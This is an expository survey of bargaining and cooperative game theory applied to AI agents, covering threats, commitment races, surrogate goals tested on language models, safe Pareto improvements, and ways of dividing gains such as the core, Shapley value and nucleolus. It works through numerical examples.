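Suppose Alice can choose a plan that gives her 6 and Bob 2, or one that gives her 2 and Bob 5. If Bob cannot do anything, the ROSE value gives Alice 6 and Bob 2. Now let Bob commit to a punishment that lowers Alice's payoff by 6 if she chooses the first plan and does nothing if she chooses the second. Her best payoff falls from 6 to 2, while the highest total only falls from 8 to 7. Bob can therefore extract 5 instead of 2, and the split becomes 4.5 for Alice and 3.5 for Bob. The split would be the same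 if the punishment lowered her payoff by 600, so conditional threats still help the agent who makes them, but beyond some point, making them harsher gives no further benefit.

A reader of the proposal raised another objection. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf of bread and can only give it to Alice or throw it away. His best payoff without her money is 0, so under the ROSE value he gets next to nothing for the loaf and can't recover the cost of his ingredients. He would have to agree on a price before baking. But if we model the sale as a negotiation in which both have to name the same price, the ROSE value splits the gain equally. The split therefore depends heavily on which options the model includes, and real agents could disagree about that.

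One commenter defended the coco value, arguing that its reliance on threats seems ugly only because of empathy and morality. If Bob cares about Alice, his utility function already includes her suffering, so he has less to gain from threatening her. Morality, on this view, reflects bargains that people have already made, and imagining these threats feels like breaking those bargains. Neither reaction shows that the coco value is the wrong ideal.

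This answers the complaint that threats are unpleasant, but Diffractor's main concern is the incentive to develop them. Under the coco value, Bob would pay up to 15 for the ability to flood the factory, even though that spending produces nothing. A defender of the coco value could reply that the agents should bargain before Bob buys the equipment. If the equipment costs 10, the coco value of this larger game gives Bob 65 for agreeing not to build it. That prevents the waste, but Alice still pays Bob 10 more than if he had never thought of the flood. The coco value is plausible as a prediction of what ruthless agents with perfect commitment would agree on, but it seems a poor rule for designers to build into their agents, because it makes those agents profitable targets.

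### Commitment races

In Nash's model, both agents choose their threats at the same time and then always agree. Real agents might commit at different times, and before they have talked at all. The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve:

| Payoffs (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Agent 2 dares | Agent 2 swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
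| Agent 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Agent 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If Agent 1 visibly commits to daring, Agent 2's best response is to swerve, and Agent 1 gets 5. But if both commit to daring before either sees the other's commitment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that some agents will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. He is concerned with agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will give in to a threat if giving in is now its best option, even if the other side created the situation maliciously, so other agents have a reason to commit before it does.

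Suppose Agent 1 thinks that Agent 2 is committing to dare at the same moment with probability p, and will otherwise swerve. With the payoffs in the table, Agent 1 gets an average of 5 − 14p from committing to dare and 3 − 2p from swerving, so committing is better if p is below 1/6. The earlier Agent 1 acts, the less likely it is that Agent 2 has already committed, so the agents race to commit first. But an agent that commits early knows less about the other agent and has had less time to think.

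A policy of never giving in to threats can still lead to conflict, because agents can disagree about who is threatening whom. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, Agent 1 plans not to swerve, and Agent 2 says it won't swerve either unless they flip a coin to decide who does. Agent 1 can call this a threat and refuse. If Agent 2 regards Agent 1's insistence on not swerving as a threat, it refuses as well, and they crash.

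One proposed remedy is a compulsory waiting period. Commitments don't bind until the period ends, when each agent can confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others have done. As noted in the proposal, this creates new races over timing, which would need their own rules. It also requires a way to stop agents from secretly binding themselves before the period ends.

It is unclear how serious a threat commitment races are. Kokotajlo described his claims as vague and weakly held, although an update to *The Commitment Races problem* says that the argument has held up. Yudkowsky expects highly capable agents to avoid such races. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges 2021) argues that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems, and that making each system faithful to its owner's goals would not solve it either, since two perfectly loyal agents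 can still end up in conflict. Torges thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. This seems right at least for commitments that developers build in from the start, since an agent can't reconsider a commitment it has no power to withdraw.

### Surrogate goals

Bargaining can fail even if everyone understands the dangers, so some researchers have looked for ways to make failure less harmful. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed one called surrogate goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a company leaves the local market. The company could tell its AI agent to care just as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the advertisements. The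 rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs it the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the company loses nothing.

In the reservoir example, Alice's owner could tell her that if Bob follows the electricity price and burns 20 of his profit, she should treat that as if it were a flood. Bob could then threaten this instead of a flood, since either would leave him with 20. The negotiated split would still be 10 and 70, but if the talks failed, Alice's owner would get 10 instead of −40. A surrogate goal therefore protects the target if talks fail but doesn't improve its share of a deal.

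This is also why a threatener has little reason to object. If Alice committed never to give in, Bob would lose his bargaining power, and he might try to pre-empt the commitment. A surrogate goal leaves him as well off as before, and Alice's owner does not have to work out how strong Bob's position is.

The method works only if the threatener believes that the agent cares equally about both threats. If Bob suspects that Alice cares less about burned money, he will threaten the flood. Even if he believes that she cares equally about both, he has no reason to choose the harmless threat over the flood. Alice's owner could give him one by making her slightly less likely to give in to the flood threat, but this could backfire if Bob carelessly overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens a flood anyway.

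Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and measured how often the model gave in. They compared three main approaches:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
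- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to the ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less likely to give in. In the last step, the model sees only an ordinary threat.

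Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and prompting far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, which matter because an agent could waste its owner's resources on saving strangers' money. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the method changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

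The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. Some models initially refused to give in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to write more detailed instructions before they could test anything. More importantly, the experiments covered only the target's behavior, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real or switch to the harmless threat.

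### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a concept that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no agent worse off, however the agents would have played the original game, and leaves some agent better off in at least one case. Nobody has to predict what would have happened without the change.

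Chicken shows why this is useful. The agents could flip a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 5 from daring and will refuse the coin flip. Talking about their expectations may not help, since both have a reason to claim that they intend to dare.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a version with a solution. Agent 2 has an additional action, conceding, which gives Agent 1 a payoff of 8 and Agent 2 a payoff of 0 whatever Agent 1 does. Agent 2 always does better by swerving, so it would never normally concede. The agents now agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" only as labels, and commit to what they will really do for each pair of labels:

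| Labels chosen | Original payoffs | What the agents really do | New payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Agent 2 concedes and Agent 1 pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Agent 2 concedes and Agent 1 pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Agent 2 concedes and Agent 1 pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

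Every new payoff is halfway between the old payoff and 5. The choice between the labels therefore has the same structure as the original choice, so the agents have no reason to play differently. An agent that expects to get 5 still expects 5, and if it is wrong, it gets −2 instead of −9.

The guarantee depends on keeping some risk of a crash. If two agents that both chose "dare" never crashed, daring would be more attractive than before, and the agents might choose it more often.

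The argument assumes that the agents never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally for games from which all such inferior actions have been removed. This assumption is plausible for agents that care only about payoffs, but less so for today's language models. In the experiments on surrogate goals, simply telling a model to treat two threats alike was not enough to make it do so.

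In random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between agents substantially increased both how often these improvements existed and how much they were worth. They generated 50,000 games of each size from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9.

Even so, payments alone cannot improve the symmetrical version of Chicken if the agents have no option to concede, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest total payoff, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The agents still choose "dare" or "swerve", but they commit to swerve either way and use payments to recreate the payoffs their choices would originally have produced. If both choose "dare", they pay the outsider a total of 24, which leaves them with −9 each. The outsider pays them in advance for the chance of receiving this 24. If each agent chooses "dare" with probability 1/6, that chance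 is worth 24/36 = 2/3, so the advance payment raises the agents' average total from 5⅓ to 6.

This is like insurance in reverse. The agents receive a fixed sum now and pay out when things go badly. They need enough money to pay, and they must not be able to commit to daring before the sale, since that would raise the price. The outsider must also have no influence over their choices.

The same reasoning can help a third party who sets the rules for others' interactions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. If one game is a safe improvement on the other, that person can choose it without predicting how Alice and Bob would play either game. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could compare sets of rules this way.

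### Agreeing on which improvement to make

A game may have several safe improvements that favour different agents, so the agents can carry their original dispute over into the choice of which one to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments tend to make this choice harder, because agents can use them to redistribute the gain.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that can read each other's source code. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 gives the owners payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

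DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each lists the better outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose one that is on both lists. If no outcome is on both lists, they follow their original plans. In the example, both programs could still plan to insist on their favourite slots, but accept slot 3 if those plans would make them miss the meeting.

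An agent might worry that its willingness to accept slot 3 would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by letting each list depend on the other program, so an agent can offer slot 3 only when it would otherwise get something worse. They prove that each agent then has no reason to refuse outcomes that guarantee both sides at least a certain minimum. An agent's minimum is its lowest payoff anywhere on the Pareto frontier, which is 1 for each owner in the example. Slot 3 gives the other side no more than it would get by losing the dispute entirely, so the other side gains nothing by holding out for this concession.

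The proof assumes that each agent is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly, which neural networks cannot yet do. The guaranteed minimum can also be very low. If two agents are dividing $100, the frontier includes the deals that give one agent everything, so each agent's guaranteed minimum is $0. The guarantee then protects an agent only from conflicts that would leave it worse off than getting nothing.

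## How three or more agents can divide a gain

When three agents bargain, any two of them can make a deal without the third, whereas the only alternative for two agents is no deal. A division among three therefore has to satisfy pairs as well as individuals. For example, agents A, B and C, with their processors, factory data and cheap power, each make 0 alone. In thousands of dollars a year, A and B can make 90 together, A and C 60, B and C 30, and all three 120.

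### The core

The core is the set of divisions of the total that no group could improve on by leaving. If A and B received less than 90 between them, they could drop C and both do better. So they need at least 90 of the 120, which leaves at most 30 for C. By the same reasoning, B can get at most 60 and A at most 90. Any division of the 120 within these limits is in the core, provided nobody gets less than 0.

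An equal split of 40 each is not in the core, because A and B would get 80 together but could make 90 without C. The core still allows very different divisions, including (90, 30, 0), which gives C nothing, and (30, 60, 30), which gives A no more than C. Only A is sure of a positive share, because B and C together can get at most 90 of the 120.

In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) treats the core as a prediction of what happens when any group is free to leave, and the Shapley value as a recommendation that agents who contribute more get more.

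### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gain in 1953. If the agents join the venture one at a time, an agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which its arrival raises the total. The rule gives each agent its Shapley value, which is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
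| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

In the order C, A, B, for example, C adds nothing, A raises the total from 0 to 60, and B raises it from 60 to 120. For n agents, the share of agent i is

Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every group S that contains i, and s is the size of the group. The fraction is the probability that i arrives just after the other members of S and before everyone else.

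Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total that all the agents make together.
- **Symmetry.** Two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy.** An agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If the agents take part in two ventures, their shares of the combined venture are the sums of their shares of each.

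Breaking the example into pieces shows why these conditions leave only one answer. One piece is worth 90 whenever A and B are both present. Another is worth 60 whenever A and C are present, and a third is worth 30 whenever B and C are. These add up to 180 when all three agents are present, so a final piece subtracts 60 in that case to bring the total to 120. C adds nothing to the first piece, and A and B are interchangeable in it, so C gets nothing from it while A and B get 45 each. By the same reasoning, A and C get 30 each from the second piece, and B and C get 15 each from the third. The final piece takes 20 from each agent. Additivity lets us add up each agent's shares, so A gets 45 + 30 − 20 = 55.

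Additivity is also the hardest condition to justify as a principle of fairness, and Serrano regards it as little more than a mathematical convenience. But in 1985, H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without additivity. He replaced it and the dummy condition with the requirement that an agent's share depend only on its own marginal contributions.

The uniqueness depends on having a value for every group. Curello and Jindani (2025), in *Bargaining with transfers*, consider agents that must choose one plan together and can pay each other, but cannot form smaller groups. In their example, two towns choose a site for a park that costs 10. One site is worth 10 to the first town and 5 to the second, and the other is worth 5 and 8. Additivity and several other conditions select the site with the higher total value, but allow a family of rules for sharing the cost. The towns' net gains could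 range from (3.5, 1.5) to (5, 0), depending on how much weight the rule gives to the second town's preference for the other site.

### The nucleolus

In the example, the Shapley value is in the core, but it gives A and B together only 95, which is 5 more than they could make without C. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, leaves a larger margin. It is based on each group's complaint, which is v(S) minus what the members of S receive. If the complaint is positive, the group would gain that much by leaving, and if it is negative, the group would lose that much. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

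In the example, the tightest conflict is between C and the pair of A and B. If C gets 15, its complaint is −15. A and B then share 105, so their complaint is also 90 − 105 = −15. Any change in C's share would make one of these complaints larger. We divide the 105 so that the complaint of A and C equals that of B and C. This requires A to get 30 more than B, so A gets 67.5 and B gets 37.5.

| Complaint of | Equal split (40, 40, 40) | Shapley value (55, 40, 25) | Nucleolus (67.5, 37.5, 15) |
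| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| A and C | −20 | −20 | −22.5 |
| B and C | −50 | −35 | −22.5 |
| A | −40 | −55 | −67.5 |
| B | −40 | −40 | −37.5 |
| C | −40 | −25 | −15 |

*Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (2016) explains that the nucleolus exists and is unique if some division gives every agent at least what it could make alone, and that it lies in the core, the set of stable divisions, whenever the core is not empty. These properties are useful where a stable division always exists. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) finds that the energy-sharing games it studies always have one.

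The larger margin matters if the coalition values are only estimates. Suppose the agents fix their shares and A and B then discover that they could make 100 without C. They would want to abandon the Shapley division, which gives them 95, but not the nucleolus, which gives them 105.

The nucleolus is not additive, so agents can gain by combining or splitting contracts. Suppose B and C also have a side project that earns 6 and does not involve A. If they divide that money separately, each gets 3, and the total shares of A, B and C under the nucleolus are 67.5, 40.5 and 18. If one contract covers both ventures, the shares are 66, 42 and 18, so A loses 1.5 to B because of a project A has no part in. The Shapley value gives 55, 43 and 28 either way. Agents that can easily split and combine contracts would have many such disputes under the nucleolus. Avoiding them seems a better reason to want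 additivity than mathematical convenience.

### When no stable division exists

Now suppose that every pair can make 90 and all three can still make 120. Each pair needs at least 90, so the three pairs' shares must add up to at least 270. That sum counts every agent twice, so the agents need at least 270/2 = 135 in total. They have only 120, so the core is empty.

Whatever split is proposed, two of the agents can do better by making a separate deal. If the three agents plan to take 40 each, A and B can leave and take 45 each. That leaves C with nothing, so C can offer A 60 and keep 30. B can then offer C 40 and keep 50, and so on.

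Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found the general condition for a core to exist. Suppose each agent divides one unit of time among the groups it belongs to, and a group that works for a fraction of the time earns that fraction of its value. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than v(N), the total for all the agents working together. In symbols, if λ(S) is the fraction of time that group S works, and the fractions for the groups containing each agent add up to 1, then

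Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N).

If every pair works half the time, the pairs earn 3 × 45 = 135, which is more than 120. In the original example, the pairs earn only 45 + 30 + 15 = 90 on the same timetable. For three agents with superadditive values, this is the only timetable we need to check.

An outsider can restore the core by offering the agents a payment that they receive only if they all stay together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest payment that is enough. Here it is 135 − 120 = 15, which allows each agent to get 45. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents might find this worthwhile, since a split into a pair and a single agent would waste 30.

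The subsidy can be much larger in bigger groups. Bachrach and colleagues prove that for n agents with superadditive values, it never exceeds (√n − 1) × v(N), where v(N) is what all the agents can make together. They also show that the subsidy needed in some large games is close to this limit. For 100 agents, the limit is nine times v(N).

A penalty for leaving could replace the subsidy. If each agent gets 40, every pair has a complaint of 10, so a penalty of at least 10 for any pair that leaves would keep the group together. Nobody would have to pay it, but the agents would have to accept it before any pair made its own deal.

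The Shapley value exists even when the core is empty, but it does not then guarantee stability. Serrano illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats in which any 51 votes can pass a bill worth 1. Two parties have 48 seats each and four have 1 seat each. The Shapley value gives 0.3 to each large party and 0.1 to each small one. A small party completes a majority only when it arrives fourth, after exactly one of the large parties, which happens in a tenth of all orders of arrival. Because the core is empty, some majority could get more for its members than this division gives them.

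### When the Shapley value is outside the core

The Shapley value can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty. The standard example is a market for gloves. One agent owns a left-hand glove, two others own a right-hand glove each, and a matching pair sells for 60. The left-glove owner can make the full 60 with either of the others, so neither right-glove owner is needed, and the core contains only (60, 0, 0). The Shapley value is (40, 10, 10), which gives the left-glove owner and one right-glove owner 50 together, when they could leave and make 60.

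The core reflects competition. If one right-glove owner asks for 10, the other can offer to take 5, and so on down to zero. The result can therefore be extremely sensitive to small differences in supply. With 100 left gloves and 101 right gloves, the market can still make 100 pairs without any particular right-glove owner, so every one of them gets 0 in the core. If one right glove disappears, the core allows any price from 0 to 60. The extra glove barely changes the Shapley value, which gives about 27 to each right-glove owner and 32 to each left-glove owner, compared with 30 each when the numbers are equal.

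AI agents that are easy to copy are likely to be in the right-glove owners' position. If anyone can run another copy of Agent A and processors are plentiful, A will get little in the core, however much its work is worth. The right-glove owners could resist by binding themselves to sell only together, unless the left-glove owner makes a deal with one of them first.

### What binding commitment changes

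No group can leave a fully binding agreement, so the core matters mainly before the agents sign. If every pair can make 90 and all three agents sign a contract for 40 each, a large enough penalty for leaving will make that division last even though the core is empty. But no division is safe during the negotiations, and binding commitments also allow two of the agents to sign a contract for 45 each before the third can make a counter-offer.

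If the agents cannot make binding commitments, a division has to stay acceptable as circumstances change. Suppose B hands over its data at the start of the project. Once A has a copy, A and C can make the full 120 without B, so the most B can get in the core falls from 60 to 0. B should insist on a binding contract or payment in advance.

*The Subgame Perfect Core* (Chander and Wooders, 2016) analyses how coalition values change during a game. Agents with no decisions left cannot join a group that leaves the deal, and the others can change only what has not yet happened. In the paper's example, Agent 1 can stop, which gives payoffs of (2, 1), with Agent 1's listed first, or continue and let Agent 2 choose between (4, 2) and (1, 3). Without a deal, Agent 1 expects Agent 2 to choose (1, 3), so it stops and Agent 2 gets 1. A fully binding deal could therefore give Agent 2 as little as 1 out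 of the best total of 6. But if Agent 2 can still choose on its turn, it can get 3 by itself, so the deal has to give it at least 3.

Chance events can have the same effect. Suppose A and B could make either 60 or 120 without C, and all three agents settle their shares before they know which. If C is due 25 and A and B then learn that they could make 120 without it, they will want to leave. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) describes a stricter version of the core for agents that cannot commit in advance. The division must be in the core in every possible outcome, so C would get nothing whenever A and B could make 120 without it.

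A threat to leave is also weaker if the departing group cannot bind its own members. In the example where every pair can make 90, A has little reason to leave with B if C can then tempt B away. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) considers games in which groups can leave at any time, and notes that a threat to leave is not credible if the group could not sustain the gain it hopes for.

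### What a group is worth when outsiders can interfere

Suppose that C can cut the power to A and B's joint project, reducing their profit from 90 to 30. The traditional definition of a coalition's value assumes the worst case, so v(AB) falls to 30 and the Shapley value changes from (55, 40, 25) to (45, 30, 45).

The shares would be the same even if C lost heavily by cutting the power, because the worst-case calculation leaves out any loss to the agent that makes the threat. Shapley acknowledged this problem in 1953.

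In 1963, John Harsanyi extended the two-agent fight over relative payoffs that underlies the coco value to groups. Let δ(S) be the largest lead that group S can guarantee itself over everyone else. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for the shares. An agent's share is found by averaging δ(S) over the groups of each size that contain the agent, then averaging those results over all sizes.

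If cutting the power costs C 50, C can reduce A and B's lead over it from 90 to 30 + 50 = 80, so δ(C) is −80. With A, C leads by 60, and with B, it leads by 30, for an average of 45. All three together have 120. C's share is therefore

(−80 + 45 + 120)/3 = 28.3.

| How we value a group | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C cannot cut the power | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Worst case, whatever the cut costs C | 45 | 30 | 45 |
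| Fight, if the cut costs C nothing | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Fight, if the cut costs C 50 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 28.3 |
| Fight, if the cut costs C 60 or more | 55 | 40 | 25 |

Kohlberg and Neyman prove that these shares are the only ones that satisfy versions of Shapley's four conditions and a condition on threats. Under the condition on threats, everyone gets 0 if the best joint total is 0 and no group can secure a higher total than the remaining agents when the two sides compete. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) proves a similar result for games in which the agents' actions at each step affect the situation they face next.

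A third approach is to assume that outsiders pursue their own interests, which fits Ray's example of the two competing firms. C would not pay 50 to cut the power, so A and B would still be worth 90. Chander and Wooders take this approach and assume that outsiders act separately. Assuming self-interest can also account for outsiders that help a group. If several countries agree to reduce their emissions, for example, the countries outside the agreement may still make some reductions, whereas the worst-case assumption is that they pollute as much as possible.

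A fuller description, which economists call a partition function, would list a group's value for every way the outsiders might organise themselves. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) instead lists a group's possible threats separately from what the group can achieve for its own members.

The right definition depends on what the agents can commit to. If C can bind itself to cut the power at a cost of 50, the fight reasonably measures its bargaining position. If it cannot, A and B should ignore the threat, and the assumption that outsiders pursue their own interests is more accurate. When threats are costly, the worst case is hard to defend whether or not C can commit, because it gives C 45 even if cutting the power would ruin it.

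### Computing the shares for many agents

Calculating the Shapley value exactly generally requires the value of every possible group, and 100 agents can form about 10³⁰ groups. The usual alternative is to estimate the Shapley value by randomly sampling orders in which the agents could join and averaging each agent's marginal contribution across those orders.

In the three-agent example, A's contributions have a standard deviation of about 40, so the typical error in its estimated share is about 4 after 100 random orders and 0.4 after 10,000. The number of orders needed depends on how much the contributions vary, rather than directly on the number of agents. With 100 agents, using 10,000 orders means calculating at most a million group values. The estimated shares also add up to the correct total, because the contributions in each order add up to it.

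Agents that care only about their average payoff could draw one random order and give each agent its marginal contribution in that order. Each agent would get its Shapley value on average, and only n group values would have to be worked out. But A would get nothing a third of the time, so the agents would have to commit to the result before the draw and use a lottery that none of them could rig.

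Sampling is also useful in training. Garrido-Merchán pairs the Shapley value with credit assignment in reinforcement learning, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a team's reward.

Checking whether a division is in the core is much harder, because a sample of groups can easily miss the one that would gain by leaving. Sampling has the same problem with the nucleolus, which depends on the largest complaints. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) describes the standard method for finding the nucleolus, which solves a sequence of optimisation problems that take every group into account. Bachrach and colleagues show that even the cost of stability is hard to compute exactly in weighted voting games, but they give an efficient way to approximate it. A large population of AI agents could therefore estimate fair shares with fairly little computation and still not know whether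 some group has a reason to reject them.

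## How coalitions form and who is left out

The core and the Shapley value divide a gain among agents that have already joined one group. Agents first form that group by making offers and accepting or refusing them, and the rules for doing so affect who joins and what each agent gets. The example of A, B and C shows how much these rules matter. Each agent makes 0 alone, A and B can make 90 together, A and C 60, B and C 30, and all three 120.

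### Offers that everyone has to accept

*Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) models talks in which every offer goes to the whole group. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a division. If all the others accept, the talks end. If anyone refuses, either the same agents try again or, with some probability, the proposer drops out with nothing and the others continue without it.

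In the simplest case, a refused proposer always drops out. If B and C refuse A's offer, they have only 30 to divide and can expect 15 each. So A offers each of them 15 and keeps 90. B has to offer A and C 30 each, because they could make 60 without B. C has to offer A and B 45 each.

| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 30 |
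| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

Each agent's average payoff is its Shapley value. A proposer keeps what it adds to the other agents' total, as if it had joined last. When someone else proposes, an agent gets what it could expect in the group without that proposer, where the same reasoning applies. Averaging over proposers therefore gives the same result as averaging over the orders in which agents could join.

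If a proposer whose offer is refused drops out only 10% of the time, the average payoffs stay the same, but each agent's actual payoff depends less on who proposes. A then gets 58.5 when it proposes, 52.5 when B does and 54 when C does.

The averages do change if delay is costly. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014), in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*, give the agents a discount factor d and call the talks' chance of continuing with everyone after a refusal ρ. For A, B and C, the average payoffs are then a mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split, with a weight on the Shapley value of

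d(1 − ρ) / (1 − dρ).

If both numbers are 0.9, the weight is 0.47, and A, B and C get about 47, 40 and 33. A proposer has power because it may drop out and take its contribution with it. The others have power because a refusal delays the deal, which lowers the proposer's payoff too. Even when delay lowers payoffs only slightly, as it does for fast software, the result is close to the Shapley value only if the risk of a dropout in each round is large compared with the loss from delay.

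The result also depends on who drops out. In another version by Hart and Mas-Colell, a refusal can remove one of the agents that received the offer, rather than the proposer, and the outcome is on average an equal split. It is hard to say which version is closer to real negotiations, where agents rarely drop out because of one refusal.

Under all these rules, C always gets a share because no offer can leave it out. This works only if something stops A and B from signing a separate contract during the talks.

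### Offers to a chosen few

Chatterjee and colleagues removed this restriction in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (1993). A proposer chooses which agents to invite and how to divide the gain. If all the invited agents accept, the coalition leaves and any remaining agents go on bargaining. As in Rubinstein's model, delay is costly and an agent that refuses an offer makes the next one.

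Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and A makes the first offer. If A approaches only B, the two bargain over 90, and A keeps 47.4 while B gets 42.6. Including C would add 30 to the total, but C could refuse A's offer and propose a three-way deal a round later that gave it 34.7, which is worth 31.3 now. A would therefore have to offer C at least 31.3, which is more than the 30 C adds. That would leave A with only 46.1, so A makes a deal with B alone.

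B would do the same if it started. Only C would propose the full group, so whenever A or B starts, C gets nothing and the three agents together lose 30. A gains just 1.3 by excluding C. This gain shrinks towards zero as the agents become more patient, but the loss stays at 30.

Suppose all three agents always proposed the full group. Each could refuse an offer and make the same kind of offer itself, so patient agents would end up with about 40 each. But A could then give B 40 and keep 50 of the 90 that the two can make without C. Patient agents will therefore form the full group, whoever starts, only if no smaller group is worth more per member. The example fails this condition because A and B are worth 45 each as a pair but only 40 each in the full group. The condition is strict, since it holds only when an equal split is in the core.

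According to *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, agents can form inefficient smaller groups under some or all orders of proposers. For A, B and C, whether this happens depends on the order. If every pair could make 90, two agents would leave the third out whoever proposed first.

When the agents do reach an efficient outcome, their payoffs approach a point in the core as they become more patient. In the example, that point is (45, 45, 30), the most equal division in the core. A gets no more than B, even though A and C could make more together than B and C could. A would keep only about 30 from a deal with C, so that option does not help it in bargaining with B.

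C's bargaining power works against it here. C would accept 25 rather than get nothing, but A knows that C would ask for more once invited. A binding commitment to accept any share of at least 25 could help C, because A and B would then have 5 more to divide if they included C than if they left it out.

These predictions assume that an agent's choices depend only on the current offer and who is still bargaining. Without that assumption, the game has many other equilibria with three or more agents. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, use similar rules and admit that there is no logically convincing way to exclude those equilibria.

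### Choosing every proposer at random

In *A noncooperative coalitional bargaining game with random proposers* (1997), Akira Okada studied bargaining in which each proposer is chosen at random, even after a refusal. An agent that refuses an offer can no longer count on making the next one, so other agents can get its consent by offering it less.

With a discount factor of 0.9, A and B now include C about 95% of the time when they propose. If they always included C, it would expect 40 and demand 36, which is more than the 30 it adds. If they never included C, it would accept about 13, so they would gain by including it. In equilibrium, A and B leave C out just often enough that it will accept 30. C always proposes the full group, so that group forms about 97% of the time overall.

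The table compares the three sets of rules. Delay is free in the first row, and the discount factor is 0.9 in the others.

| Rules | Full group forms | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every offer goes to everyone | Always | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Refuser proposes next, A starts | Never | 47.4 | 42.6 | 0 |
| Refuser proposes next, C starts | Always | 42.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
| Random proposer in every round (average) | 97% | 42.9 | 42.9 | 33.3 |

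The condition on value per member still determines whether patient agents are certain to form the full group, but failing it causes a much smaller loss when every proposer is chosen at random. The average loss is then about 1, compared with 20 if only the first proposer were chosen at random and whoever refused an offer made the next one.

Choosing proposers at random does much less to help the full group form when the core is empty. If every pair can make 90 and all three can make 120, the full group forms only a third of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 3% of the time with 0.99. In the original example, greater patience (a higher discount factor) instead lowers the chance of excluding C, from about 3% to 0.5%.

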